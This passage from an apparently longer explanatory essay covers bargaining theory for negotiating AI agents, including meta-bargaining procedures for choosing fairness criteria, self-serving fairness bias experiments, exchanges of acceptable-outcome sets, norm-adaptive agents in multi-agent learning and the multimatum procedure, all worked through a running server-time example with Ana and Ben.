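Sometimes the criterion will go against her. Suppose Ana and Ben also have 100 units of storage to divide, and this time Ana can use at most 60. The Kalai-Smorodinsky criterion now gives her 37.5, and the Nash criterion gives her 50. If she could choose a criterion for each division, she would name Kalai-Smorodinsky for the server time and Nash for the storage, and claim 112.5 of the 200 units. If she has to use the same criterion for both, she and Ben each get 100 units in total whichever she names, so neither gains from having their preferred criterion adopted, though they still disagree about which is fair.

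That result depends on each party having the limit equally often. If Ben has the limit in three out of four problems, Ana averages 56.25 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky criterion and 50 under the Nash criterion. She still prefers the Kalai-Smorodinsky criterion, though the average amount at stake per problem has fallen from 12.5 units to 6.25. A party that knows which problems it will mostly face can therefore choose a criterion for the results it produces, just as it could choose a number.

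An announced criterion is still cheap talk unless Ana binds herself to it. If she and the other bargainer will meet only once, he cannot catch her being inconsistent later. He can check her arithmetic only if both of them know the facts it uses, such as his limit.

### Van Damme's procedure

If the announced criteria clash, Ana and Ben need a way to settle on one outcome. They could each name several criteria they would accept and hope for an overlap. The procedure in Van Damme's paper works even when each names only one. Economists call this meta-bargaining, because the parties choose the criteria they bargain with.

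Each side names a criterion once, at the start. The procedure applies both criteria to the problem and records what each side would get under its own. These are the two claims. It then deletes every outcome that would give either side more than it claimed, and applies the same two criteria to the outcomes that remain. The steps repeat until the claims fit together or come as close to fitting as one likes. With Ana naming Kalai-Smorodinsky and Ben naming Nash, the first four rounds go as follows:

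| Round | Most Ana could get | Most Ben could get | Ana's claim | Ben's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 62.5 | 50 |
| 2 | 62.5 | 50 | 55.6 | 50 |
| 3 | 55.6 | 50 | 52.6 | 50 |
| 4 | 52.6 | 50 | 51.3 | 50 |

Ana's criterion depends on each person's best possible gain. The first deletion lowers Ana's best possible gain from 100 to 62.5, but Ben's only from 60 to 50, so her claim falls. Her lower claim leads to another deletion, and the process repeats, with her claim approaching 50. Ben's claim stays the same because the Nash criterion satisfies contraction independence, which means it keeps selecting the even split as long as that split remains available. No deletion removes the even split.

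This is also why Nash is the equilibrium announcement. Suppose Ben names Nash. If Ana names a criterion that gives her less than 50, she gets at most that smaller amount. If she names one that gives her more than 50, Ben still claims 50, so she gets at most 50. She therefore can't do better than naming Nash, which gives her exactly 50. The same holds for Ben, and the argument doesn't depend on these particular numbers. But if both name Kalai-Smorodinsky, Ben gets 37.5 and can raise his share to 50 by switching to Nash. Van Damme proved that among the criteria with his four properties, only Nash is an equilibrium in every bargaining problem.

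The procedure would break down if the parties could name any criterion. If Ana named the criterion "everything for Ana", she would claim 100 in every round, and her claim would never become compatible with Ben's. Symmetry rules that criterion out. Scale invariance rules out the egalitarian criterion, which could also cause a deadlock. Suppose again that Ana counts two points for each unit, and that Ben names the egalitarian criterion while she names Nash. He claims 60 units, she claims 50, and neither claim ever falls, because both criteria satisfy contraction independence. Van Damme's class avoids this deadlock because, by Nash's theorem, it contains only one criterion with that property.

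The drawback is that someone who sincerely believes in the egalitarian or the utilitarian criterion cannot announce it. *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* (Trockel, 2002) removes this restriction. Its version allows any criterion and any number of parties, and still supports the Nash solution.

Van Damme's procedure can also waste part of the gain. If each side names the criterion that favours the other, their claims of 50 and 37.5 add up to less than 100, and the remaining 12.5 units go unused, just as in the plain demand game. Naeve-Steinweg (1999), in *A note on van Damme's mechanism*, identified this failure of Pareto-optimality and proposed a modified version that avoids it and still makes the Nash solution the equilibrium announcement.

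A supporter of the Kalai-Smorodinsky criterion has a deeper objection. Ana can still use 100 units of server time after the first deletion, which changes only the list of outcomes under discussion, yet the procedure treats her best possible gain as if it had fallen to 62.5. Nash disagreed with Kalai and Smorodinsky about whether such deletions should affect a fair share. Van Damme's procedure makes them repeatedly, which works against every criterion that takes the deleted outcomes into account but not against the Nash criterion. The Nash criterion's success under this procedure is therefore weak evidence that it is the fairer one.

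Ana also learns little about Ben's values when he names Nash, because naming it would be his best choice under this procedure even if he privately thought an unequal split was fair.

### How the reconciliation rule decides the winner

Changing the procedure can change which criterion wins. Two years after van Damme's paper, Youngsub Chun modified the procedure so that only the Kalai-Smorodinsky criterion is an equilibrium in every problem. Chun's version is not Pareto-optimal either, and Naeve-Steinweg fixed this in *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* (2002) without changing which criterion wins. In *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* (1997), she had modified Chun's procedure in a different way, so that only the egalitarian criterion is an equilibrium in every problem.

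This is easier to see with much cruder rules, which look neutral but each have a fairness criterion built in. Suppose Ana and Ben agree to compare the outcomes their two criteria select and adopt the one with the larger product of gains. A party that names Nash can never lose, because the Nash criterion selects the largest product by definition. Suppose they instead calculate what fraction of its best possible gain each side gets, and adopt the outcome in which the smaller of the two fractions is larger. Kalai-Smorodinsky then beats Nash, because it gives both sides 62.5 per cent while Nash gives Ana only 50. If they adopt the outcome in which the smaller of the two gains is larger, nothing can beat the egalitarian criterion.

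Other procedures seek a compromise between the announced criteria. Anbarci and Yi (1992), in *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining*, proposed the Minimal Agreement Procedure, which improves the disagreement point in stages until it reaches a Pareto-optimal outcome. Suppose each stage guarantees both sides the smaller of the two payoffs proposed for them. Ana's criterion proposes 62.5 for her and 37.5 for Ben, and Ben's proposes 50 for each, so Ana is guaranteed 50 and Ben 37.5. This leaves 12.5 units in dispute. Ben could receive all of them without reaching his limit, so both criteria divide them equally, and the final split is 56.25 for Ana and 43.75 for Ben.

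This suits sincere parties, but they would need limits on which criteria they can name. If Ana names "everything for Ana" and Ben sincerely names Nash, each stage guarantees her half of what remains and him nothing, so she ends up with all 100 units. If Ben instead names "everything for Ben", no stage guarantees either of them anything, and the procedure never starts.

Averaging is a more familiar way to compromise. At each step, the average of the two proposed outcomes becomes the new disagreement point, and the parties apply their criteria again to whatever remains. If Ana and Ben are sincere, the first average gives Ana 56.25 and Ben 43.75, which uses all the server time. But if Ana names a criterion that gives her everything while Ben sincerely names Nash, the average of (100, 0) and (50, 50) gives her 75. Naeve-Steinweg (1997), in *The Averaging Mechanism*, showed that each party does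 best to name the criterion that gives it everything, whatever the other side names.

If both do so, one proposal gives Ana 100 and Ben nothing, and the other gives Ben 60 and Ana nothing. The average guarantees Ana 50 and Ben 30. Each then claims all of the remaining 20 units, which they split equally, so Ana ends with 60 and Ben with 40. Economists call this outcome the discrete Raiffa solution. It wastes nothing and both sides can predict it, but the announcements no longer reflect what either side considers fair.

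A rule can even produce a criterion that neither party named. *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems* (Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza, 2012) describes a procedure called Unanimous-Concession. It leads the parties to the Nash solution when they start from two egalitarian criteria that are duals of each other.

In the running example, the choice of rule matters as much as the original choice of criterion:

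| Reconciliation rule | What the parties name | Ana, Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Van Damme's procedure | Both name Nash | 50, 50 |
| Naeve-Steinweg's egalitarian variant | Both name egalitarian | 50, 50 |
| Raising the disagreement point | Each names their own criterion sincerely | 56.25, 43.75 |
| Averaging | Each names "everything for me" | 60, 40 |
| Chun's procedure | Both name Kalai-Smorodinsky | 62.5, 37.5 |

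Ana wants Chun's procedure and Ben wants van Damme's. The two procedures differ by 12.5 units, the same amount by which Ana's and Ben's original demands conflicted. Agreeing on a reconciliation rule is therefore itself a bargaining problem, and if they try to agree on one after they both know Ben's limit, it is the same problem they started with.

They could also choose the rule by one of the methods proposed in *Compromising on Compromise Rules* (Barberà, 2021), in which one party draws up a shortlist and the other chooses from it. If Ana had to shortlist three of the five rules in the table, she would list the bottom three, and Ben would choose raising the disagreement point, the best of them for him. If Ben drew up the list instead, he would include the top three, and Ana would choose the same compromise. In *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026), the second party can also reject the first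 party's set of options and answer with a set at least as large, from which the first party must choose.

Shortlists don't remove the conflict entirely, because the middle of the list depends on which rules are on it. If Ana could add two more rules that favour her, the compromise would move from 56.25 to 60. The parties still have to accept a starting point that neither bargained over.

It helps more to choose the rule for many problems at once, before anyone knows who will have the limit. If each side is equally likely to have it, Ana and Ben both expect 50 units per problem under every rule in the table. Averaging gives Ana 60 when Ben has the limit and 40 when she does, and the other rules also balance out. The designers of two agents could then pick any of these rules without giving anything up. This assumes that people who don't yet know their role choose differently from people who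 do, which psychologists and economists have tested.

### Self-serving judgments of fairness

People who know which side they are on tend to find the principle that favours them more convincing. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes an experiment by David Messick and Keith Sentis that shows this. Participants imagined that one person had worked for seven hours and another for ten, and that the first had received $25. When asked what the other should get, those in the role of the ten-hour worker said $35.24 on average, and those in the role of the seven-hour worker said $30.29.

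The ten-hour worker would get $25 under the familiar principle of equal pay, and $35.71 under the equally familiar principle of equal pay per hour. The ten-hour workers came close to the hourly figure, while the seven-hour workers averaged about halfway between the two. Both groups had the same facts, and neither asked for anything outrageous. Ana and Ben's dispute also involves two defensible principles, and each person's role makes one of them more attractive.

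The bias appears in real negotiations too. Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein asked representatives of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which districts they considered comparable to their own. Each side can call a salary fair by pointing to what comparable districts pay. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, count the survey as evidence of a self-serving bias, and *Creating Convergence* reports that the bias was related to breakdowns in negotiations. However, Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, notes that the representatives may have answered strategically and that some other factor could explain both their choice of districts and the strikes.

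Laboratory experiments can separate these explanations. In *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) had people bargain under the threat of a strike that would cost both sides money, and found that the bargainers' judgments of a fair outcome favoured their own side. But a link between this bias and failed deals would not show that one causes the other, because a combative person might both overrate their own case and refuse to settle.

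Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, solved this by varying only the point at which participants learned their roles. Pairs of participants read 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sought $100,000 from a car driver, and each knew the other had the same materials. Before negotiating, each participant wrote down what a neutral third party would consider a fair settlement and guessed what the judge had awarded. A guess within $5,000 of the award earned a bonus.

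Each pair then had 30 minutes to settle. The defendant started with $10 of real money, and every $10,000 in the case was worth $1. Every five minutes, both sides submitted a figure at the same time. If the figures overlapped, the case settled at the midpoint. If not, each side paid $5,000 in legal fees. The procedure resembled a Nash demand game with up to six attempts. If all six failed, the judge's actual award of $30,560 applied. Half the pairs learned who was plaintiff and who was defendant before they read the case. The others learned their roles after reading it and making both judgments, just before they negotiated.

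About 94 per cent of the pairs who learned their roles late reached a settlement, compared with about 72 per cent of those who knew them from the start. Both groups had the same facts, time and incentives to win once the bargaining began. According to Autor, the timing of the roles no longer seems to matter when the analysis accounts for the gap between the two sides' judgments. This suggests that learning the roles early prevented deals by widening that gap.

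Because the experiment paid a bonus for accuracy, people who exaggerated to the experimenter could only lose money, so those with biased guesses probably believed them. Babcock and Loewenstein attribute the bias to people giving more weight to evidence that supports their side once they know which side they are on. Even if Ben is right that Ana sincerely believes in the Kalai-Smorodinsky criterion, he might therefore be wrong to conclude that she chose it impartially, and asking her whether she means it would not help him find out.

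### Fixing principles before roles are known

These results partly support the common advice to agree on principles before anyone knows which side they will be on. The participants formed an opinion about a single case while they had no stake in it, but they did not adopt, announce or bind themselves to a principle. Their opinion later made them easier to bargain with, which is good evidence that the order of events affects what people consider fair. The experiment does not show how much people would gain by telling each other their principles, or whether they would stick to a principle that turned out to work against them.

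The participants also did not know their roles in advance, because the experimenters assigned them at random. Outside the laboratory, people often have a good idea of what theirs will be. A company that builds a purchasing agent knows that the agent will mostly be buying. If Ana's designers know that she can use any amount of server time and that most of her partners can't, they can see which criterion will favour her before she meets Ben. In the earlier calculation, where Ben had the limit in three problems out of four, choosing a criterion in advance removed only half of the average amount at stake. To remove more, the two sides need a set of problems in which neither can predict its position, or someone with no stake in the results to choose the criterion for them.

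People who choose a fairness criterion before they know their roles tend towards the utilitarian outcome, as long as they measure both players' payoffs on the same scale and do not mind risk. In the smallest example that Stastny and colleagues used, the parties choose between payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2). Someone equally likely to be either player expects 2.5 from the first and 2 from the second, so a person who cares only about the average will choose the first, which has the larger total. A more cautious person may prefer the certain 2. They can still disagree about how much risk to accept, rather than about who should win.

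Warning people about the bias doesn't work when they already know their roles. In research that *Creating Convergence* summarises, such a warning changed neither the size of the bias nor the number of settlements. People expected the other side to be biased but thought they themselves were immune.

A more specific instruction worked much better. Babcock and colleagues used the same lawsuit with 98 business students, whose results counted towards their grades in a negotiation class. All of them knew their roles before they read the case. Half of the students then had to list the weaknesses in their own case before they made their judgments. Of the 26 pairs without this task, 35 per cent failed to settle, compared with 4 per cent of the 23 pairs with it. Plaintiffs expected the judge to award more than defendants did, by an average of $21,783 without the task and $4,676 with it. The pairs who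 listed weaknesses also settled sooner and had about half the legal costs.

The experiment had only 49 pairs, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, and Babcock and colleagues acknowledge that the students may have picked up on what the experimenters wanted. The experiment also left out the strategic reasons people have for holding out in real lawsuits, such as wanting to set a precedent. But the exercise takes little effort, and each side can do it alone. For instance, before letting Ana announce the Kalai-Smorodinsky criterion, her designers could list the problems in which she would lose the most by it and ask whether they would still defend it there.

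## Declaring a set of acceptable outcomes or norms

Ana and Ben can each declare everything they would accept, instead of only the criterion they like best. If their declarations overlap, they can look for a deal there.

### What an overlap settles

Suppose Ana declares that she will accept any split that gives her at least 45 units of server time, and Ben declares that he will accept any that gives him at least 30. Ben's condition leaves at most 70 for Ana, so both would accept any split that gives her between 45 and 70. That range includes both splits they have been arguing about, which give Ana 50 and 62.5. The declarations therefore don't settle whether to use the Nash or the Kalai-Smorodinsky criterion, but they do show that each side would accept the other's preferred split rather than lose the deal.

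Ana and Ben still need a rule for choosing within the overlap, since they could clash again if they went back to naming numbers. The midpoint gives Ana 57.5, while the Nash criterion, applied to the original problem, still gives her 50 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky criterion 62.5. If Ana and Ben have both declared their sets sincerely, the choice of rule matters as much as the choice of criterion did.

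Under any such rule, a player gives up less by declaring a modest minimum than by making a modest demand. If Ana demanded 45 in the Nash demand game and Ben demanded 30, they would get those amounts and waste 25 units. If they declare the same numbers as minimums, they share the 25 units. But Ana can still gain by overstating her minimum. Under the midpoint rule, if she raises it from 45 to 55, her share rises from 57.5 to 62.5. If Ben also raises his, from 30 to 50, no division meets both minimums.

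In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) argue that programs that can read each other's code and adjust their declared sets to it have no reason to fight over the rule for picking a split from the overlap. If the rule always picks the split that is best for Ben, Ana can declare the share she actually wants as her minimum, and Ben can do the same if it picks the best one for Ana. The two sides must use the same rule, but neither needs to insist on a particular one, because each can get the same result by changing its set, so they conflict over the sets instead.

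The parties can also declare sets of acceptable criteria. If Ana accepts Kalai-Smorodinsky or Nash, and Ben accepts Nash or egalitarian, they can use the Nash criterion in every problem they face. They should compare the criteria's outcomes as well as their names. If Ben accepted only the egalitarian criterion, he and Ana would have no criterion in common, but they could still reach a deal here because the Nash and egalitarian criteria both give 50 each.

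### Exchanging sets of acceptable deals

The computer scientists Rosenschein and Genesereth proposed this kind of exchange for software agents in *Deals Among Rational Agents* (1985). They wanted agents that could represent different owners, such as automated secretaries arranging a meeting, and objected that almost all researchers studying groups of artificial agents assumed the agents had the same goals. In their model, each agent names an offer group, the set of joint outcomes it will accept. If exactly one outcome appears in every offer group, it becomes the deal. If several do, a fair arbiter picks one. The agents must then carry out the deal. If no outcome appears in every group, each agent makes whatever move it had planned to make without a deal.

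An agent that is satisfied with some payoff should also be satisfied with a higher one, so the lowest payoff it accepts determines its whole offer group, the set of outcomes it declares acceptable. Rosenschein and Genesereth proved that an agent can always safely include its own favourite outcome. If the other agents' offers do not depend on its own, it can safely leave out any other outcome that is no better than what it could secure without a deal. In the prisoner's dilemma, these and similar arguments lead both agents to offer mutual cooperation. Neither can then betray the other, because the deal is binding.

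The method can fail when the agents prefer different deals. In one example, a version of Chicken, each agent gets 3 if both yield, and otherwise one can get 5 while the other gets 2. If both accept anything from 3 up, their offer groups share only the outcome that pays 3 each. If both accept anything from 2 up, they share all three outcomes, and a random choice among these pays each agent 3.33 on average, so both gain from being more flexible. But an agent that expects the other to accept 2 does best to offer only the outcome that pays it 5. If both reason this way, they make no deal.

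Rosenschein and Genesereth suggested letting agents offer several outcomes as a package, which the other side must match exactly. In the contract game, where one contract gives Ana 3 and Ben 1 and the other gives Ana 1 and Ben 3, Ana could offer "both contracts, with the arbiter choosing" and refuse to accept either contract by itself. Ben then can't take only the contract he prefers. If he offers the same package, each gets 2 on average, and if he holds out for his favourite, he gets nothing. The package lets Ana be flexible without being exploited, but only if both sides think of the same package. Ben could instead offer one in which the arbiter picks his contract two times out of three, which wouldn't match Ana's.

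### Training agents with one norm or several

Stastny and colleagues applied the idea to separately trained agents that learn by trial and error. Their smallest test was a repeated version of the game in which the utilitarian criterion favours payoffs of (4, 1) and the egalitarian criterion favours (2, 2). Both players get nothing if their choices don't match, so ordinary greed does not explain why trained agents fail to cooperate here.

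The team also built a more complicated game in which a red player and a blue player collect coins on a grid. Two coins appear at a time. The players can collect a "cooperation coin" only by stepping on it together, and it benefits one of them more than the other. Only the player of the matching colour can collect a "disagreement coin". The players earn the largest total if they always take the cooperation coin. A criterion that also penalises inequality lets the player who gains less occasionally take a disagreement coin.

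For comparison, the team used the repeated prisoner's dilemma and an older coin game, both of which have one obvious way to cooperate. They trained agents with two methods. In Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA, each agent accounts for how its own changes will affect what the other agent learns next, and the designer specifies no fairness criterion. The other method, a variant of an algorithm called approximate Markov tit-for-tat, uses a criterion that the designer chooses. The agent learns a cooperative policy that does best by that criterion and a punishment policy for when the other side defects. Some of these agents used the utilitarian criterion and others used one that subtracts a penalty for unequal rewards.

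The team tested agents with the partners they had trained with (self-play) and with partners trained separately (cross-play). The team scored each pair from 0 (failed cooperation) to 1 (the best possible result by at least one of the criteria in use). Agents usually cooperated in cross-play when the game had one obvious way to do so. In the two games with competing norms, cross-play scores fell slightly when both agents had the same criterion and sharply when they had different ones.

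In the repeated game above, some pairs of LOLA agents learned to play (4, 1) and others (2, 2), even though no designer had given them different criteria. Both kinds of pair did well in self-play, but an agent from one kind failed when matched with an agent from the other. A company that tests its agent only against copies trained alongside it would miss this problem.

The evidence has some gaps. In the repeated game, training with the utilitarian criterion sometimes produced the egalitarian outcome, and the team discarded those agents. In the new coin game, nearly all LOLA agents learned something close to the egalitarian outcome, so pairs labelled as having different norms actually had similar ones and did not fail much more often than other pairs. The sharp drop therefore comes mainly from agents whose norms really differed.

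Stastny and colleagues attributed the failures in the repeated game to agents that had a single criterion and no way to respond to a partner using a different one. They attributed the failures in the new coin game to such agents sometimes mistaking a partner's use of a different impartial criterion for defection and punishing the partner.

Their remedy was what they call a norm-adaptive policy. A norm, as they define it, includes a way to behave, a test for whether someone has departed from it, and a punishment for doing so. A norm-adaptive policy can follow more than one norm and chooses between them in response to what has happened so far. The version they built holds a set of fairness criteria and works as follows:

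1. The agent picks a criterion from its set, either at random or in order of preference, and plays the cooperative policy for it.
2. It watches the partner and first checks whether the partner is following a different criterion. If so, it picks again from its own set.
3. If a different criterion does not explain the partner's behaviour and the agent detects defection, it punishes.

The order of the checks stops the agent from punishing a partner merely for having a different idea of fairness. In the repeated game, agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no criterion in common.

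The coin game gave a similar but less tidy result. Rows show the set of criteria held by one player and columns the set held by the other:

| | Utilitarian only | Inequality-averse only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian only** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Inequality-averse only** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Both** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The worst pairing scored 0.12. The score rose to 0.91 when the player in the utilitarian role accepted both criteria, and to 0.69 when only the other player did. Two agents that each insisted on a different criterion scored 0.92 when they swapped roles, probably because each then held the criterion that favoured the other, so neither objected to what the other did.

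Stastny and colleagues argue that when an agent adds criteria to its set, both sides end up at least as well off as before. This is plausible when the partner has only one criterion, though even then the agents may lose time finding it. A utilitarian agent scored 0.69 with a flexible partner and 0.82 with another utilitarian. The argument fails when the partner is flexible, because an agent that sticks to its favourite criterion can count on getting it, but if it adds another, the pair will sometimes settle on that one instead.

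### What changes if the agents state their sets

These agents never told each other anything about norms but inferred them from behaviour, which takes time. Suppose two agents in the repeated game both accept the utilitarian and the egalitarian criterion, pick between them at random and need one round to notice a mismatch. They match with probability 1/2 in each round, so they lose one round on average before they coordinate. If they had stated which criteria they accepted and used a shared coin flip to choose between the ones they had in common, they would have lost none.

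The difference grows with the size of the sets. In a game with more outcomes, two agents might each hold five criteria and share only one, with every criterion leading to a different outcome. If they pick at random, they have a 1 in 25 chance of both choosing the shared criterion in a given round. Over 20 rounds, the length of an episode in the experiments with the smaller game, they would have a 44 per cent chance of never coordinating. Stastny and colleagues suggest that agents with many criteria should more often pick the ones their partners are likely to use. An agent that knew its partner's set would not have to guess. In a one-off deal like the division of server time, agents have no earlier rounds to learn from, so stating the sets is the only way to find the overlap in time.

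Declaring these sets would also make it easier for an agent to tell whether its partner is defecting or following a different norm, because the agent could compare the partner's actions with the partner's declaration. A partner could abuse this by declaring a "norm" that excuses whatever it wants to take. The agents could guard against that by recognising only impartial criteria, although a partner could still choose whichever of these gives it the best result.

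The drawback is that a declaration reveals how flexible an agent is. If Ana announces that she accepts both Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky, Ben can answer that he accepts only Nash. An agent that infers norms from behaviour doesn't reveal its flexibility in advance, so a stubborn partner has to hold out to discover it. In a game of 20 rounds, this protects the flexible agent very little, because under the assumptions above, a partner who holds out loses only one round on average and then gets its way for the rest of the game. The protection is much greater in a one-off deal, where a partner who holds out and guesses wrong loses the whole deal.

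An agent that declares a set still relies on the other assumptions in these experiments. Each agent knew the other's rewards, which it would also need to know to apply a declared criterion. It could follow only the criteria its designers had listed, and it might still mistake a partner with an unlisted norm for a defector. Stastny and colleagues proposed training agents that could discuss principles with each other, for instance by debating what properties a fair rule should have.

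Later research has addressed part of this problem. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) describes agents that learn a community's existing norms by observation and comply with them. It leaves to future work how agents could decide when a norm is worth following, or create new norms by agreement. Such agents may not need a fixed list, but observation helps less when two newcomers who have learned different norms meet.

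### When a narrower set pays

In the experiments, an agent open to both criteria followed the inequality-averse one if its partner accepted nothing else. Stastny and colleagues call this a trade-off between exploitability and robustness. An agent that can cooperate with more kinds of partner can also lose more to partners who refuse to compromise.

They argue that no design can remove the trade-off. In their repeated game, suppose the first player follows the utilitarian norm and the second follows the egalitarian one, and that each norm is an equilibrium when both players follow it. Because the egalitarian norm is an equilibrium, the first player can do no better against this partner than switch to it, which earns 2. Similarly, the second player can get at most 1. Two agents who stay with different norms can therefore get at most (2, 1), which is what Rabin's Pareto meet minimum would give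 them. To do better against partners with other norms, an agent has to depart from equilibrium, and some partner can then take advantage of it. The limit applies even if the agents can exchange messages.

The agents can also do much worse than (2, 1). If each follows its own norm until the other departs from it and then punishes forever, they end up punishing each other.

Ana's flexibility gets her 50 instead of nothing when she meets a Ben who will only ever accept the Nash criterion. But it hurts her when Ben would have accepted either criterion and narrows his set because he knows she is flexible. To decide how wide a set to declare, she has to estimate how likely she is to meet a partner who would accept both.

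Suppose each side must choose between declaring only its favourite outcome and declaring both, and that they declare at the same time. The declarations are binding, and if both sides accept both outcomes, a fair coin decides. In the contract game, this gives the following payoffs, with Ana's first:

| | Ben accepts only his favourite | Ben accepts both |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana accepts only her favourite** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
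| **Ana accepts both** | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

The exchange of sets has turned the contract game into a game of Chicken. By narrowing her set, Ana gains 1 if Ben accepts both contracts and loses 1 if he accepts only his favourite. She should therefore do it only if she thinks he is more likely than not to accept both. In general, a narrow set pays if

*p* × (favourite − coin toss) > (1 − *p*) × (other outcome − no deal),

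where *p* is the probability that the partner accepts both outcomes and the other terms are the party's own payoffs. The table applies this to the three disputes discussed so far:

| Who is deciding | Gain if the partner accepts both | Loss if the partner is also narrow | A narrow set pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either side in the contract game | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| First player, (4, 1) or (2, 2) | 1 | 2 | 67% |
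| Second player, (4, 1) or (2, 2) | 0.5 | 1 | 67% |
| Ben, Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky | 6.25 | 37.5 | 86% |
| Ana, Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky | 6.25 | 50 | 89% |

Ana and Ben disagree about only 12.5 of the 100 units, so each would need to be very confident that the other is flexible before narrowing their own set. When the two outcomes are further apart, as in the contract game, holding out is tempting with much less confidence.

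If every designer reasons this way, one possible result is that some agents accept both options, others accept only one, and the two choices do equally well. In the contract game, half the agents would accept both contracts. Pairs would fail to agree a quarter of the time, and each side would average 1.5, compared with less than 1 from any number of rounds of non-binding announcements. In the dispute over server time, 8 out of 9 agents in Ben's position and 6 out of 7 in Ana's would accept both criteria, so one pair in 63 would clash. Ana would average 55.6 and Ben 42.9, compared with 50 and 37.5 in the demand game when both randomise. Binding sets therefore help both sides even when each is tempted to narrow its own set.

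The calculation has other equilibria, in which one side always holds out and the other always gives way. It also assumes that neither side sees the other's set before declaring its own. If Ben could see that Ana's set was narrow and fixed, he would have to accept her favourite.

### Sets that depend on the other side's set

An agent might avoid some of these losses by making its flexibility conditional. DiGiovanni and colleagues show why an unconditional set of acceptable outcomes can be a poor choice even for an agent that badly wants a deal. An outcome that prevents a clash with one partner can replace a better outcome that the agent would have reached with another partner.

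Suppose Ana's set starts at 55 and she is considering lowering it to 50. The rule picks the most equal split in the overlap between her set and Ben's. If Ben insists on at least 50, lowering it gets her 50 units instead of no deal. If Ben would accept 40, the overlap with her original set runs from 55 to 60, and she gets 55. Lowering the start to 50 extends the overlap down to 50, which the rule then picks, so she loses 5 units.

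If Ana's program can read Ben's, it can accept 50 only when Ben's program would refuse 55. Ana then gets 55 if Ben would agree to it and 50 if he would not. Rosenschein and Genesereth had noticed a perverse version of such a partner, who accepts an agent's best outcome only if the agent has also offered a poor one. The agent would then have to offer deals that it would otherwise leave out.

But a conditional set gives Ben a new reason to look stubborn. If he knows that Ana will drop to 50 for a partner who refuses 55, he can rewrite his program to refuse 55. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that partners will not react this way to the outcomes they recommend adding. They defend the assumption by recommending only outcomes that would not tempt the partner to exclude something better for the agent. Ana's drop from 55 to 50 would not meet that condition, because a flexible Ben, who would have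 accepted 55, gains 5 units by refusing it.

### Making a narrow set costly

Ana and Ben could also change the procedure to penalise a narrow set. Shortlists do this to some extent, because one party has to propose several options and the other chooses among them. In *On the Selection of Arbitrators*, De Clippel, Eliaz and Knight compared shortlisting with a common method in which two parties veto and rank candidate arbitrators at the same time. Shortlisting did better in both their theoretical analysis and their experiments.

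The economists Federico Echenique and Matías Núñez extended the idea to problems with infinitely many outcomes in *Compromise by "multimatum"*. In their procedure, the first party proposes a set of outcomes. The second party either picks one of them or proposes a set at least as large, from which the first party must choose.

Suppose Ana and Ben use the multimatum to choose among the full splits, in which Ana gets between 40 and 100, and measure the size of a set by the range of shares it covers. If Ana proposes every share from 80 to 100, her set covers 20 units. Ben would get only 20 by picking the best split for him. If he rejects the set, he can answer with the shares from 40 to 60, which also cover 20 units. Ana then takes 60, leaving Ben 40. The next table shows what happens with this and two wider proposals:

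| Shares for Ana in her proposal | Ben's best pick gives him | Ben gets by countering | Ana ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 to 100 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 70 to 100 | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| 60 to 100 | 40 | 20 | 60 |

Ana does best with the middle proposal, which gives her 70 and Ben 30. If she asks for more, Ben can answer with an equally narrow set, and if she asks for less, he accepts what she offers. They reach the same split if Ben goes first. When sets only have to overlap, Ana gains by being narrow if Ben is flexible, but in the multimatum a narrow proposal allows Ben to be just as narrow.

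Echenique and Núñez proved that, under fairly general conditions, players who look ahead always reach a compromise, defined as an outcome that makes the smaller of the two parties' scores as large as possible. A party's score for an outcome is the fraction of all possible outcomes that are no better for that party. Someone who imposes the procedure doesn't need to know what either party wants, but the parties need to know each other's preferences to work out their best moves.

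The split depends on which outcomes are on the list and how the parties measure the size of a set of outcomes. Ana and Ben could also list splits that leave some server time unused, and measure size by area on a graph of their two shares. The compromise would then be 58 for Ana and 42 for Ben, which each of them prefers to 79 per cent of the listed outcomes. Neither would want the wasteful splits, but adding them to the list would leave Ana with 12 fewer units. Echenique and Núñez show that, with a suitable measure of size, the procedure can select any Pareto-optimal outcome that gives neither party its favourite. Whoever chooses the measure therefore has as much influence as someone who chooses a reconciliation rule.

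The procedure can also leave a party that cares about fairness with less. In one application, two people who dislike inequality divide a dollar, and the one who is more troubled by being ahead receives the smaller share. Echenique and Núñez leave laboratory tests to later work and suggest that feelings about fairness may affect whether the second party accepts the first proposal. The multimatum also works for only two parties and gives neither a way to walk away. The first party must choose from the counterproposal even if everything in it is worse than no deal, so a party with a good alternative might not agree to use the procedure.

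## Getting truthful disclosure when limits are private

Now suppose that Ana and Ben each have an offer of server time from another supplier, which they can take only if they make no deal. Ana's offer is for 45 units and Ben's is for 30, and neither knows the size of the other's. These amounts are their reservation values. They add up to 75 units, so a deal over the 100 units would give Ana and Ben 25 more in total than they could get without one.

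If they honestly declare these minimums and take the midpoint of the overlap, Ana again gets 57.5 units and Ben gets 42.5, so each gains 12.5 over their outside offer.

### Why a party overstates its limit

As before, the midpoint rule rewards a party that overstates its minimum. If Ben declares 45 instead of 30, he gets 50 units, 7.5 more than he would get by being honest, and Ana can gain the same amount by declaring 60. If both do so, their minimums add up to 105 and they lose the deal. The table shows their gains over their outside offers, with Ana's first:

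| | Ben declares 30 (true) | Ben declares 45 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana declares 45 (true)** | 12.5, 12.5 | 5, 20 |
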